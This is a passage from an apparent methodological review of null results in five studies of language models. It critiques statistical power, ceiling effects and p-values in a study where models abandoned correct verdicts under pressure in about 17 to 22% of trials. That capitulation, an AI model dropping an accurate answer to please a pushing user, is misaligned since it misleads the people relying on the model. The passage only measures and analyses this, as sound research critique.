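Jittham also tested the ceiling explanation across models, by correlating the share each model called truthful at the start with how often it abandoned a correct verdict under pressure. The correlation was −0.16, with p = 0.77 and a 95% interval from about −0.85 to +0.70. Jittham calls this result "inconclusive, not evidence against the ceiling effect" and calculates that detecting a correlation of 0.5 would take about 29 models. Reporting the interval and the required sample size is a good way to present a null result. However, Jittham suggests that future work use at least 15 to 20 models, which would give only about 48% to 62% power to detect a correlation of 0.5.

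The comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models is less careful. The share called truthful rose by an average of 11.3 points in the three reasoning models and 11.0 points in the three others, and Jittham concludes that the two classes drift equally under pressure. When each model is treated as one observation, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 10 points in either direction. The ceiling may also explain the close match. Among the non-reasoning models, GPT-4.1 could not have risen by more than 7.5 points, while the other two rose by an average of 14.5.

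Reasoning models abandoned a correct verdict in 17.3% of trials, and other models did so in 21.5%. The paper reports p = 0.156 for this difference, but recalculating from the same percentages gives about 0.07, with an interval for the difference from −0.3 to +8.6 percentage points. The recalculation treats all 1,200 judgments as independent, so it applies at best to these six models and not to reasoning models in general.

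### Patterns in the five studies

Most of these studies collected hundreds or thousands of responses but drew conclusions about kinds of models from only a few models. Kasat and colleagues used 13, Chae and colleagues used 10 and Jittham used 6. More responses from the same models would have done little to narrow the intervals for questions about size, training or reasoning ability. Jukiewicz's comparisons of average grades were precise because they compared particular pairs of models, so each student answer added information.

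Someone who read only the abstract or the summary table would also miss most of the careful interpretations. Chae and colleagues put their warning in an appendix, and Jittham put the clearest statement about the correlation in one too. Rauba and colleagues explain in their methods section what a non-significant result means, but their summary table states the stronger conclusion.

The best interpretations give a specific reason why the test might have missed a difference, which other researchers can check more easily than a general remark that the sample was small. Chae and colleagues pointed to unequal difficulty, and correcting for it revealed a home advantage that the original test had missed. Jittham pointed to a ceiling effect, and the odds for GPT-4.1 support that explanation, as far as the figures can be trusted.

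These five studies are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often researchers misread null results. They were also unusually easy to check because they included scores for each model or condition, but none of the published tables allows a full paired analysis of individual responses.
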